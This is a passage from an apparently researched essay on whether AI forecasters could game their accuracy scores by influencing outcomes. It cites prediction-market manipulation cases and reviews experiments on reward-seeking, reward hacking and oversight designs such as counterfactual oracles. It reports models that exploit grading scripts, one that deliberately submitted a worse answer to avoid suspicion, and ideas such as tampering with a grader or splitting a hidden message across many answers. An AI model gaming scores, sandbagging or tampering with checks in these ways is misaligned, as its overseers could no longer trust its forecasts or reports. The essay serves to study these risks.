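Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract fits this prediction. It used the same Chainlink price and was the most heavily traded contract of its type before the five-minute version launched, so there was money to be made. Yet order flow in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal afterwards. This test covers only the contract's first four months, and some traders may not yet have thought of trying to move the settlement.

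The second test came after the study's first version appeared on 30 June 2026 and Bloomberg reported on it in July. Polymarket announced a new settlement rule on 30 July, and since 14 August the five-minute contract has used prices averaged over 60 seconds. A push that raises Bitcoin by $30 for the last ten seconds now raises the settlement price by only $5. Dai and colleagues compared 79 days on either side of the change:

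| | Single reading (20 May to 6 August) | 60-second average (14 August to 31 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in last-ten-second order flow, compared with 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Near-certain side loses, burst against it | 27% | 2.5% |
| Near-certain side loses, normal cycles | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 wallets in manipulated cycles | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The researchers chose the 921 wallets as a new set, applying the same profit test to the 79 days before the change. Part of their decline would probably have happened anyway, because a group chosen for past success tends to do worse afterwards, and only 323 of them still traded under the new rule. The results for near-certain sides don't depend on which wallets the researchers chose, and they changed just as sharply. News would have kept arriving in the last ten seconds whatever formula Polymarket used, so the smaller bursts are also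 evidence against news as the cause of the earlier ones.

Traders could have adapted by trying to move the price throughout the minute, but the study found little sign of this. Other exchanges already settle similar bets using prices that are harder to move. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its Nasdaq-100 share index, which American regulators approved in April 2026, use the price from the closing auction, which matches many participants' orders at once.

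### Sensors, reporters and maps

Few forecasting questions depend on a price that anyone can trade, but many depend on a single measuring instrument or publication, and people seem to have interfered with those too.

On two evenings in April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped by 4°C and 5°C. Polymarket used that station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the second jump took 12 minutes, and one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's maximum. The French weather service complained to the police about tampering. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, or how they did it. Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, so the bets no longer relied on the suspect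 sensor but still depended on a single station.

A daily maximum is about the easiest statistic to manipulate, since one brief spike can set it. A sensor that read 5°C too high for half an hour would raise the day's average by only 0.1°C. The airport also uses the station's readings for take-offs and landings, so anyone who tampered with the sensor to win a bet may have put passengers at risk.

In March 2026, bettors tried to change how a Polymarket bet settled by pressuring a journalist. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile struck open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh on 10 March. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under Polymarket's rules an intercepted missile did not count. Fabian's *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (2026) describes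 how strangers asked him to change "missile" to "fragments" and someone circulated a forged email in which he agreed. Another bettor offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading him. A man who said he stood to lose $900,000 then sent Fabian death threats.

Fabian refused and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the threats had frightened him enough that he at least considered revising the report. An AI resolver that relied on his newspaper could not have detected the pressure on him.

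An earlier case involved an online map of the war in Ukraine by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Polymarket uses the map to settle some of its bets on the war. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that in November 2025 the map showed a Russian advance on Myrnohrad, a bet on the town's capture paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit, but it gives a later time for the edit and doesn't mention betting, so the motive remains unproven. The institute now marks on the map whether edits are in progress or final, so a betting site could protect itself by settling only on the final version.

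### A disputed vote and a lawsuit

Disputes can also arise when everyone agrees on the facts. Polymarket asked whether Strategy, a company with large Bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The company disclosed in a regulatory filing on 1 June that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Holders of the UMA token, who vote on Polymarket's disputed questions, settled on "no". Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that some of them defended the ruling because the announcement came after the deadline.

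Two traders who had bet on "yes" sued in New York on 3 July. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they allege that Polymarket added wording that effectively required public confirmation by 31 May, when the original question required only a sale. They want the $1 a share that a "yes" would have paid. Voters, however, may honestly have thought that the deadline applied to the announcement. Whoever is right, a forecaster who knew about the sale and stated 99% would have received a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible.

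### Can manipulators improve prices?

Some manipulators try to move only the market's price, not the outcome. Journalists have suspected traders on PredictIt, an American political betting site, of circulating fake opinion polls for this purpose. A trader can buy shares in a candidate, publish a poll that makes the candidate look popular, and sell before anyone checks the poll.

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that people who try to manipulate prices can make a market more accurate. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning and a manipulator drives the price up to 75 cents. Someone who knows the true chance can sell at 75 cents and expect to make 15 cents a share. The more money manipulators lose, the more others can earn by becoming well informed, and their trades correct the price. Dai and colleagues cite two other studies consistent with this argument. In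 laboratory markets, traders anticipated biased orders and discounted them, and in real markets, attempts at manipulation moved prices only briefly.

Both findings can be true, because the correction depends on an outcome that the manipulator can't change. The informed seller profits by holding the position until the election, when the votes decide what the shares are worth. In the five-minute contract, the manipulator changes what the shares are worth. A trader who sold "up" shares after correctly judging that Bitcoin was about to finish below the line loses if the manipulator pushes the price above it.

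The Bitcoin market did correct as usual, with part of the price move reversing within ten seconds, but the contract had already settled by then. If traders learn to expect such pushes, the contract's price may even become a better forecast of how the contract settles while becoming less informative about Bitcoin.

### From money to accuracy

An AI system that trades for profit has the same incentives as any other trader. One scored on accuracy can also gain by moving the settlement, but it would favour different targets.

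Traders profit most from upsets. At a price of 5 cents, $1,000 buys shares that pay $20,000 if the unlikely side wins, while $1,000 spent on the favourite at 95 cents returns $1,053. Accordingly, about half of the bursts in near-certain Bitcoin cycles ran against the favourite. The plain Brier score, unlike scores relative to other forecasters, gives no extra reward for upsets, and the likely result is usually easier to bring about. A forecaster also gains far more by fixing an even contest, which improves its expected score by 0.25, than by fixing an event with a 95% chance, which improves it by 0.0475. Its interference would seldom produce a surprising result, so it would be harder to notice than a trader's.

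A trader can bet heavily on the one question it can influence. On a benchmark that averages 1,000 questions, by contrast, fixing the outcome of a question with even odds improves the score by only 0.00025. But a trader gives up when moving the price costs more than the bet would pay, whereas a score that measures only accuracy doesn't include what the forecaster spent or damaged. The cost of moving an outcome therefore protects a company only if the company limits what its AI system can spend and do.

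Averaging would work as well against an AI system as it does against traders, because it reduces how much an attempt at manipulation moves the settlement, whatever the motive. But it requires a source that produces many readings, and the thermostat's dispatch log has only one entry for the first order.

Manipulation may be harder to detect inside a company. Public trading records made the Bitcoin study possible, and traders were among those who reported the odd temperatures in Paris. When an AI system improves its score by influencing a shipment, nobody loses a bet, so staff have less reason to investigate unless they already log and review what the system does.

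The traders in these cases wanted the money before they found a way to influence the result. Market data can't show whether training for accuracy gives an AI system a comparable motive.

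## Do trained AI systems act on these incentives?

Small AI systems act on these incentives in experiments that allow it. A brief search found no such experiment with a language-model forecaster, so most of the evidence about the systems companies use comes from other tasks, such as writing code.

### The argument and its objections

The argument that training will produce a forecaster that games its score has four premises:

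1. Gaming would raise the score.
2. Training, or the system's own search for a good answer, can find a way to do it.
3. The system has the means to carry it out.
4. Nothing penalises it enough to cancel the gain.

All four have to be true of the same system at the same time, and each is open to objection.

Gaming often wouldn't improve the score. A system on ForecastBench has to answer a fixed list of questions, many of them about elections or share prices that its forecasts hardly affect. There is more opportunity inside a company, where the staff who read a forecast can also affect the outcome, for example by deciding whether to pay for air freight. Even there the gain can be small. In Chan's example of a supplier who favours launches with good forecasts, exaggerating the forecast from 60% to 80% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.008.

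A system that returns only a number also has few means of gaming its questions, and its developer decides whether to give it email or web access. But AI systems sometimes find means that nobody intended to give them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that came across the grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. The paper also cites a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

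Developers train models not to cheat, and they penalize the cheating they catch. Some also use inoculation prompting, openly permitting an exploit during training so that a model that uses it doesn't learn to disobey. Partly because of these measures, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that models will end up pursuing reward or something like it. But a penalty deters only cheating that someone can detect, and a forecaster that quietly secures the outcome it predicted leaves a record of accurate forecasts. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing a model may only change its beliefs about what its grader rewards in that setting.

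### Past data and live outcomes

Most of the disagreement is about whether training can produce these strategies, since a model trained on past events cannot change them. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) raises this objection to Demski's story about the prediction machine. On this view, a trained predictor represents itself like any other object in the world, and would need an extra mechanism to search for self-fulfilling forecasts. Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that this is probably right if developers train on a fixed set of past events and then freeze the model. But if they keep training it on what happens after each forecast, they will favour versions whose forecasts come true.

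The forecast a system learns to give then depends on how it is trained. Suppose the electronics company publishes every forecast and trains the system on the outcomes. In supervised learning, each update moves the forecast towards what happened, as if the forecast had not affected it. On average, the forecast stops moving at a fixed point, where it equals the real probability. In Chan's example, this is an honest forecast of 60%. Reinforcement learning favours answers that scored well, whatever the reason. If each answer is scored on the outcome that followed its own publication, training leads to the forecast with the best expected score, which is 80%.

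Supervised learning on live outcomes can settle on a harmful fixed point, such as the 90% forecast of a bank run.

A learner can drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts without any reward for influence. Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in a comment on John_Maxwell's essay. A machine predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. Suppose the machine ignores its own influence and predicts each outcome as often as it occurred in the previous round. Each round then turns 1% of the remaining A predictions into B predictions. Half are gone after 69 rounds, and the machine ends up predicting only B.

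*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is partly out of date because it was written when developers trained language models mainly to predict existing text and rarely used reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. It points out that historical data doesn't reward a model for taking its own influence into account. But the data doesn't reward ignoring that influence either, because it has no cases in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome and didn't. How a model trained on this data behaves on live questions depends on how it generalises.

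Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to:

- It searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Something other than ordinary training selects for influence, such as competition between systems.
- It learns from historical data and generalises to a setting where it knows that its forecasts matter.
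- Developers build it by a method that doesn't rely on gradual corrections of its errors.

Search depends least on training, because an agent that understands how it is scored could work out the best exaggeration in Chan's example on its first attempt. Selection is the most likely to happen unnoticed, since a company that tries several systems on live questions and keeps the best scorer is already selecting on outcomes the systems may have influenced.

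Reinforcement learning has a limit, however: it can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to the way traits spread during training. In the simplest case, a share x of a model's attempts show some trait, and the next round repeats each attempt in proportion to its reward. The share then changes by

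x(1 − x) × (extra reward for attempts with the trait) / (average reward)

Suppose 5% of attempts include a message to the resolver, and these receive an average reward of 0.9 while the rest average 0.5. After one round, the share that include a message rises to 8.7%. If no attempt includes a message, the share stays at zero, however large the reward would have been. But a language model is unlikely to start at exactly zero, because its training text includes a great deal about people lobbying judges.

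In the same toy model, a trait that was not itself rewarded also became more common if it tended to accompany good answers. So a forecaster might become more persuasive only because its accurate answers tended to be more persuasive.

### Experiments in which influence was possible

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that can change the data they will later be scored on. In its simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is certain to be zero in the next round. The program can therefore reduce its later error by making a worse forecast now.

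Ordinary training, which only reduces the error in the current round, almost never produced the bad forecast. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the bad forecast, even though the measure of performance stayed the same.

A selection step wasn't always necessary. In another test, a program could accept a lower reward now to get a higher one in the next round. The researchers set a standard learning method to count only the present reward, but in three of five runs the program still chose the lower immediate reward 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last choice, high rewards kept arriving when it was making the same choice that had produced them one round earlier.

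They also simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click on. Its recommendations affect what users like and which users stay. Systems with population-based training became accurate sooner and changed their users faster than ordinary systems. Once accuracy passed 60%, they also caused more change than equally accurate ordinary systems. Some change was built into the simulation, so only the difference between the two groups is evidence of the incentive's effect.

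Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation, which suggests that a fix tested only on toy problems may fail elsewhere.

Hudson trained small neural networks to advise a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. For each action, the network forecast which of eight outcomes would follow, but it was scored only on the forecast for the action taken. Hudson calculated the training updates to reward influence on the choice as well as accuracy. The network's forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate. Its forecasts across all eight actions improved at first and then got much worse, because misleading forecasts steered the decision-maker towards predictable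 actions. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When Hudson removed the reward for influence from a network that had already learned to manipulate, further training reduced the manipulation. This experiment is the closest to a direct test, but it doesn't show whether networks would learn to manipulate under ordinary training, because Hudson built the influence into the training calculation.

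### Reward-seeking in language models

The evidence on large language models concerns a more general tendency called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model aims at whatever its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. This tendency is hard to detect because the behaviour that the grader rewards is usually also what users and developers want.

Højmark and colleagues separated them by training two copies of the same model on invented documents to give each copy different beliefs. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

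The experiments used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. The models' choices changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve a grader, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to the documents.

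If a forecaster had this tendency and believed that its resolver checked only the dispatch log, it might focus on making its forecast agree with the log. But breaking a promise to finish a coding task is very different from editing a log to match a forecast.

The result may also not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one family of models, so it can't rule out the effect in others, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces it.

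Variety in the training tasks may explain such differences. A trick that works on one coding exercise is useless on the next, but working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at first.

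The variety of forecasting questions would favour gaming only if one exploit worked on many of them, since honest forecasting works on all of them. Such an exploit is more likely when the same AI model resolves every question.

Language models do learn exploits of this general kind. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one where a model can tamper with its reward and one where it evaluates its own work. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

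### Training on resolved questions

When developers train a model on resolved questions, much of the feedback it gets is luck. For a fair coin, a forecast of 60% heads beats the correct 50% by 0.09 on the Brier score if the coin lands heads, and loses by 0.11 if it lands tails. The correct forecast is better by only 0.01 on average, so it takes around 400 tosses for the difference to stand out clearly from chance.

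Levy tested how much this matters, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model earned a reward for the right answer. In another, Levy treated the right answer as a probability, drew a random "yes" or "no" from it, and rewarded the model according to the draw. With one set of random draws, the model learned almost as well as it did from the right answers. With another set, its performance was closer to that of a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

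Levy therefore trained on the current prices of the 512 busiest questions on Polymarket instead of on outcomes. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters then matched market prices more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, but this doesn't show which would have predicted events better. A model trained this way would also learn from any prices that traders had manipulated. Training on real outcomes can still work despite the noise, since Turtel and colleagues' model improved that way.

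The same noise makes subtle gaming hard to learn. A developer would need about 5,500 live outcomes each for the honest and exaggerated forecasts to clearly see the 0.008 gain from exaggerating in Chan's example. Rigging an even contest gains 0.25 every time, so a forecaster could learn to do it in training after very few attempts. If reinforcement learning teaches a forecaster to game live outcomes, direct interference is therefore likely to appear before carefully chosen exaggerations. An agent that reasons about its score wouldn't need this experience to find either strategy.

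Models can also cheat when the outcomes are already fixed. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model to predict which of two research ideas had done better on a published benchmark. When they first tried reinforcement learning alone, they reported incomplete reasoning and consistent reward hacking, meaning that the model found ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. Training it first on examples of sound reasoning worked better, and its accuracy reached 71%. A version trained directly on the correct answers reached 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.

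### Leaked answers

A forecaster tested on past events may also know what happened, either because its training data runs later than its developer thinks or because it finds a later article. Levy tried to prevent this by giving the model a tool that shows Wikipedia pages as they stood on the supposed date of the forecast. Web search is harder to control because its date filters are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues consider leaks of this kind a main reason to distrust good results on past questions.

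A few leaks can substantially improve a model's score. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.186 finds the answers to 11% of the questions and scores perfectly on those, its average falls to about 0.165. This drop equals the whole improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training, although their set-up was designed to keep later information out. Training on leaky questions also rewards a model for getting better at finding leaks, which doesn't help it forecast real future events.

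Live questions avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet, but they also give the forecaster a chance to influence what happens. A developer who switches from past questions to live ones to make the test more trustworthy may therefore introduce an incentive to influence outcomes.

Some forecasting agents exploit flaws in test data. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave AI agents simulated monthly investment returns and asked them to build a model that would beat the historical average. In one set of simulations, Liu drew the random shocks from a limited pool, so sequences sometimes repeated. In 41 runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra submitted a model that predicted the next return by detecting repeated sequences. The instructions asked for accurate predictions, so the agent may have been doing what it was told, but its method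 would have been useless on real returns.

Liu also let agents judge whether their own forecasts would succeed. When the data contained no real pattern, four agents predicted success in 16–44% of 110 samples, while a standard statistical test gave a false alarm in 8%. Adding one sentence that demanded a 5% significance level cut the three commercial agents' false claims to 0–3%. It also made them miss more real patterns, and GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rate fell from 59% to 6%. The experiment did not reward the agents for claiming success, so low standards of evidence are a more likely explanation than gaming. Even without gaming, a company that lets a system resolve its own forecasts may find them resolved too leniently.

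### Forecasts about oneself

A forecaster has the most control over an outcome when the question is about its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The models did this badly. When they saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was just as high, at 0.28, when the models answered the same questions about AI agents in general.

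Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the trained model's predictions partly described how it had acted before training. A developer who trains a model to predict itself therefore cannot assume that the old records still describe it. The change looks like an accidental side effect of training, because a forecaster exploiting its control would have made its behaviour match its predictions.

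Blandfort and Pawar also found that models understate their harmful behaviour. The models' estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Asking a forecaster whether it would game its score is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it does.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A simulated version of the electronics company would allow a direct test. The system would forecast whether products ship on time, with access to email, parts orders and the dispatch log. Researchers would train three groups of copies of the same language model:

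| Group | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Live | The Brier score in the simulation where the system acted |
| Untouched copy | The Brier score in an identical simulation, with the same random events, where the system did nothing |
| Past records | The Brier score on shipments that are already over |

All three groups would then forecast new products with the same tools. For each product, researchers could rerun the simulation without the system's actions and measure how much those actions had improved its score. If they improved scores more in the live group than in the untouched-copy group, the reward for influence would be the likely cause, because the two groups' training would otherwise have been the same.

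Some actions, such as ordering parts early, improve the score and also help the company, so the test should include products that are likely to be late. For those products, a system could improve its score by cancelling a parts order to guarantee the delay. This would harm the company, so helpfulness alone could not explain it. Researchers could also use the method of Højmark and colleagues to teach some copies of the system that the resolver reads the dispatch log, and others that the resolver telephones the customer. If the first group tampered with the log and the second wrote to customers, that would show that they were trying to influence the ruling.

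A negative result would mean little unless gaming was possible. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes how to use interventions to detect whether outcomes depend on the predictions people receive. In this simulation, researchers could publish random forecasts and check whether the share of products shipping on time changed. They could also tell one copy of the model to get the best score by any means, to confirm that the model can game the simulation.

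If 2% of the untouched-copy group's forecasts involved interference and 10% of the live group's did, about 135 forecasts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But thousands of forecasts from one trained model are evidence about only one training run, and Levy's results varied by chance, so each group would need several separately trained models. Researchers could add a fourth group, in which they repeatedly keep only the copies with the best live scores, to test whether selection affects language models as it did Krueger and colleagues' small programs.

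## Can forecasts be scored only where they had no influence?

A forecaster can raise its score by influencing its readers only if the score depends on what happens after they read the forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed hiding a few forecasts, chosen at random, and scoring only those. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They call their design a counterfactual oracle because it scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

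### Hiding answers at random

The design has five steps:

1. Someone asks about an event or quantity that an automated grader can measure later.
2. The system answers.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer.
4. If the draw hides it, nobody ever reads it. The grader waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
5. Otherwise the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

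Suppose the draw hides a share h of the answers. Write p for the chance of the event when nobody reads a forecast, and r for the stated probability. The expected Brier score per question is

h × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] + (1 − h) × 0

An ordinary score depends on f(r), the probability after people have reacted to the forecast. Here people react only in the second term's cases, where the reward is zero whatever happens. In the first term's cases nobody has seen r, so r cannot change p, and the best answer is r = p. In Chan's example of a supplier who favours launches with good forecasts, the best answer is 60%, whereas the ordinary Brier score rewards stating 80%.

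The share h multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how much the developer learns but not which answer is best. If the draw hides 1% of answers, a company that asks 100 questions gets one scored answer and goes without a forecast on that question. The 99 answers that staff read are still forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on about 7,000 resolved questions, and collecting that many hidden answers at this rate would take about 700,000 questions. Hiding 10% would produce data ten times as fast, but staff would lose one forecast in ten.

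*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids this loss. Answers are hidden only in the system's internal model of the world, which the system uses to work out which answer would be most accurate if nobody read it. Staff then get every forecast, but they have no real hidden answers to check whether the model correctly predicts what would happen if an answer went unread.

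### When the answer describes the wrong world

A counterfactual forecast is most useful as a warning. In the outbreak example, no published forecast can be correct, but a counterfactual oracle can still give a definite answer of 80%, which is the chance of a large outbreak if officials do nothing. When officials read this and intervene, the chance falls to 25%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about risks in general, arguing that people who ask for a list of risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true.

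The answer can mislead if people take precautions when they have no forecast. For example, the electronics company might pay for air freight whenever a forecast is missing, which would give the thermostat a 95% chance of shipping on time. The system would therefore state 95%. If a manager read this and canceled the air freight as a waste of money, the chance would drop to 60%, even though the forecast was honest and the scoring worked as designed.

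Readers may also need to know how other readers will react. Boeken and colleagues mention traffic forecasts, which can prevent a jam by sending drivers elsewhere. Knowing that there would be a jam if nobody had seen the forecast doesn't tell a driver which road to take, because the other drivers have seen it too.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes a general objection to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this premise is false, so if beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes a different world from the reader's. The paper responds partly to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which outlines a system meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. Heitzig cites it as recommending counterfactual questions. The objection is strong when people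 want to know what will happen, but weaker when they are deciding whether to act, because they then need to know what would happen if they didn't.

In their own experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when the prediction stayed hidden. When people could read the prediction, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted amount. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it predicted 6, and the company earned 7.8 once the prediction was published. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. Every published prediction was too low by the same proportion, so an investor who wanted only to pick the most profitable company would still have chosen correctly.

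### Where the hiding fails

The argument for honesty holds only if the forecaster cannot affect p. Other forecasts on the same question can undermine that condition. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after the draw has hidden the first one's answer. People will then act on the second answer, and the first oracle may anticipate this.

The problem grows with the number of copies. Suppose ten companies each use a copy of the same system, and each independently hides 1% of its answers. When one copy's answer is hidden, the chance that the other nine are hidden too is one in a billion billion. Nearly every scored answer is therefore scored in a world where people have read other copies' forecasts. If the system reasons that its copies will state whatever it states, it has the same incentive to exaggerate as before, and in Chan's example it would again choose 80%. *Fundamental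 Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) doubts that an oracle would remain the only one for long, since building one would suggest that others could be built.

Updating a forecast causes the same problem. If the draw hides Tuesday's forecast for the thermostat, staff still remember Monday's. Using a single draw per question for every copy and every update would solve both problems, but rival companies would have to agree to share it.

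Hidden cases may also differ from ordinary ones. A company might choose not to hide forecasts about its most important launches, and the system would then learn only from minor ones. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends choosing the scored cases at random after the system has answered. This prevents the system from behaving one way when scored and another way when read, as long as it can't predict the choice. If it can, the score doesn't limit what it tells its readers.

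Random selection doesn't control what people do once a forecast is hidden. Staff who notice a missing forecast may call the supplier, which they wouldn't have done if the company had never used a forecasting system. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The forecast is informative only if doctors still test the treatment when the draw has hidden the forecast from them.

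Hiding the forecast also doesn't stop a system from acting by other means. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that a system can affect the world only through its answers, but many AI agents can send email or place orders. An agent could place a rush order that makes the thermostat's launch more predictable, which would improve its expected score even on a hidden question. Because it doesn't know which answers the draw will hide, it would have to interfere with about 100 launches to benefit from one. That much interference would at least be easier to notice.

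The design prevents forecasts from swaying resolvers, because resolvers never see them. Resolvers still make other mistakes, and a forecaster can still improve its score by predicting those mistakes.

But the automated grader does receive the answer. Wei Dai first argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) that this was safe if the grader only measured the distance between the answer and an independently recorded outcome. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the grader is still a physical machine, which a sufficiently capable system might tamper with. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, doesn't reward tampering, so the danger lies in models that come to aim at tampering in some other way. Wei Dai then accepted that scores can't distinguish a model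 that aims at accuracy from one that aims at a good recorded score, because the two behave the same way until the second gets a chance to tamper.

Finally, the system may doubt that a hidden answer will stay hidden. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that people will read the answer, its influence in Chan's example shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04, and the best answer is 60.4%. At a 50% chance, the best answer is only 63.3%. Small doubts therefore matter little when the answer is a number, because an exaggerated answer is less accurate if it stays hidden.

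Written explanations are riskier. Attaching a persuasive message to an honest number doesn't lower the forecaster's score if nobody reads it, so even a tiny chance that someone will could give the forecaster a reason to include it. Wei Dai also worries that a system might give the answers a hostile party would reward if it expects that party to seize control of its training signal one day.

### Short lists of answers

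Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design deals with dangerous messages. People read every answer, but the system must choose each one from a short list they have checked beforehand. The most restrictive list contains only "yes" and "no". If the list is longer, the designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones. The messages are then too short to contain blackmail or a clever argument for giving the system more power.

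Limiting the forecaster to a list of answers does not stop a forecast from fulfilling itself. If the list is 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, the forecaster in Chan's example can still choose 80%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the system answers. Asking which company's shares will do best next week is acceptable if naming a company doesn't push its shares to the top. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

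Answers that are harmless on their own can also combine into a harmful message. Suppose designers consider any message of up to five bits safe, which is enough to pick one of 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask two systems for five bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before requesting the second. If both rewards depend on the complete answer, each system can supply half of a dangerous message.

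The same concern arises when one system answers many questions. A forecast in whole percentages carries less than seven bits, but the 1,000 forecasts in a ForecastBench round carry about 6,700, enough for more than 800 characters of text. The design therefore requires a system that pursues the reward for its current answer and ignores later rewards. Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that selecting the best performers over many rounds can undermine that.

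### Auditing the forecaster

Chan keeps the published forecasts and adds a penalty for departing from p, the probability without influence. In this model, an auditor is more likely to catch a larger misstatement, and the forecaster pays a cost c when caught. If the chance of being caught is (r − p)², the best report under the Brier score is

r = p + a(2p − 1) / (2 − 4a + 2c)

where a is the strength of the forecast's influence. With p = 60% and a = 0.4, the forecaster states 80% if there are no audits and 63.3% if c = 1. To keep the exaggeration down to one percentage point, c must be 3.8, nearly four times the worst possible Brier score. No finite penalty removes it entirely.

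Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score. The forecaster instead receives a fixed payment, minus the expected cost of an audit, and does best by stating exactly p. But the auditor can't measure a departure from p without knowing p, and Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. A company wouldn't need a forecaster if it knew p for every launch, but it could investigate a few launches thoroughly, or estimate p for a group of similar launches from cases in which it had hidden the forecast.

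Chan also doubts that anyone can impose an audit cost on an algorithm, which has no salary to lose. But a developer could subtract the cost from the model's reward during training, so the lack of a reliable p seems to be the bigger obstacle there.

### Training towards a fixed point

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that people will read the forecast, and they look for training objectives that lead to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. Like supervised learning on live outcomes, these objectives improve the forecast while treating the probability of the event as given.

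For the Brier score, the effect of a small change in r has two parts. If q = f(r) is the real probability, the slope of the expected score is

2(r − q) + (1 − 2r) × f′(r)

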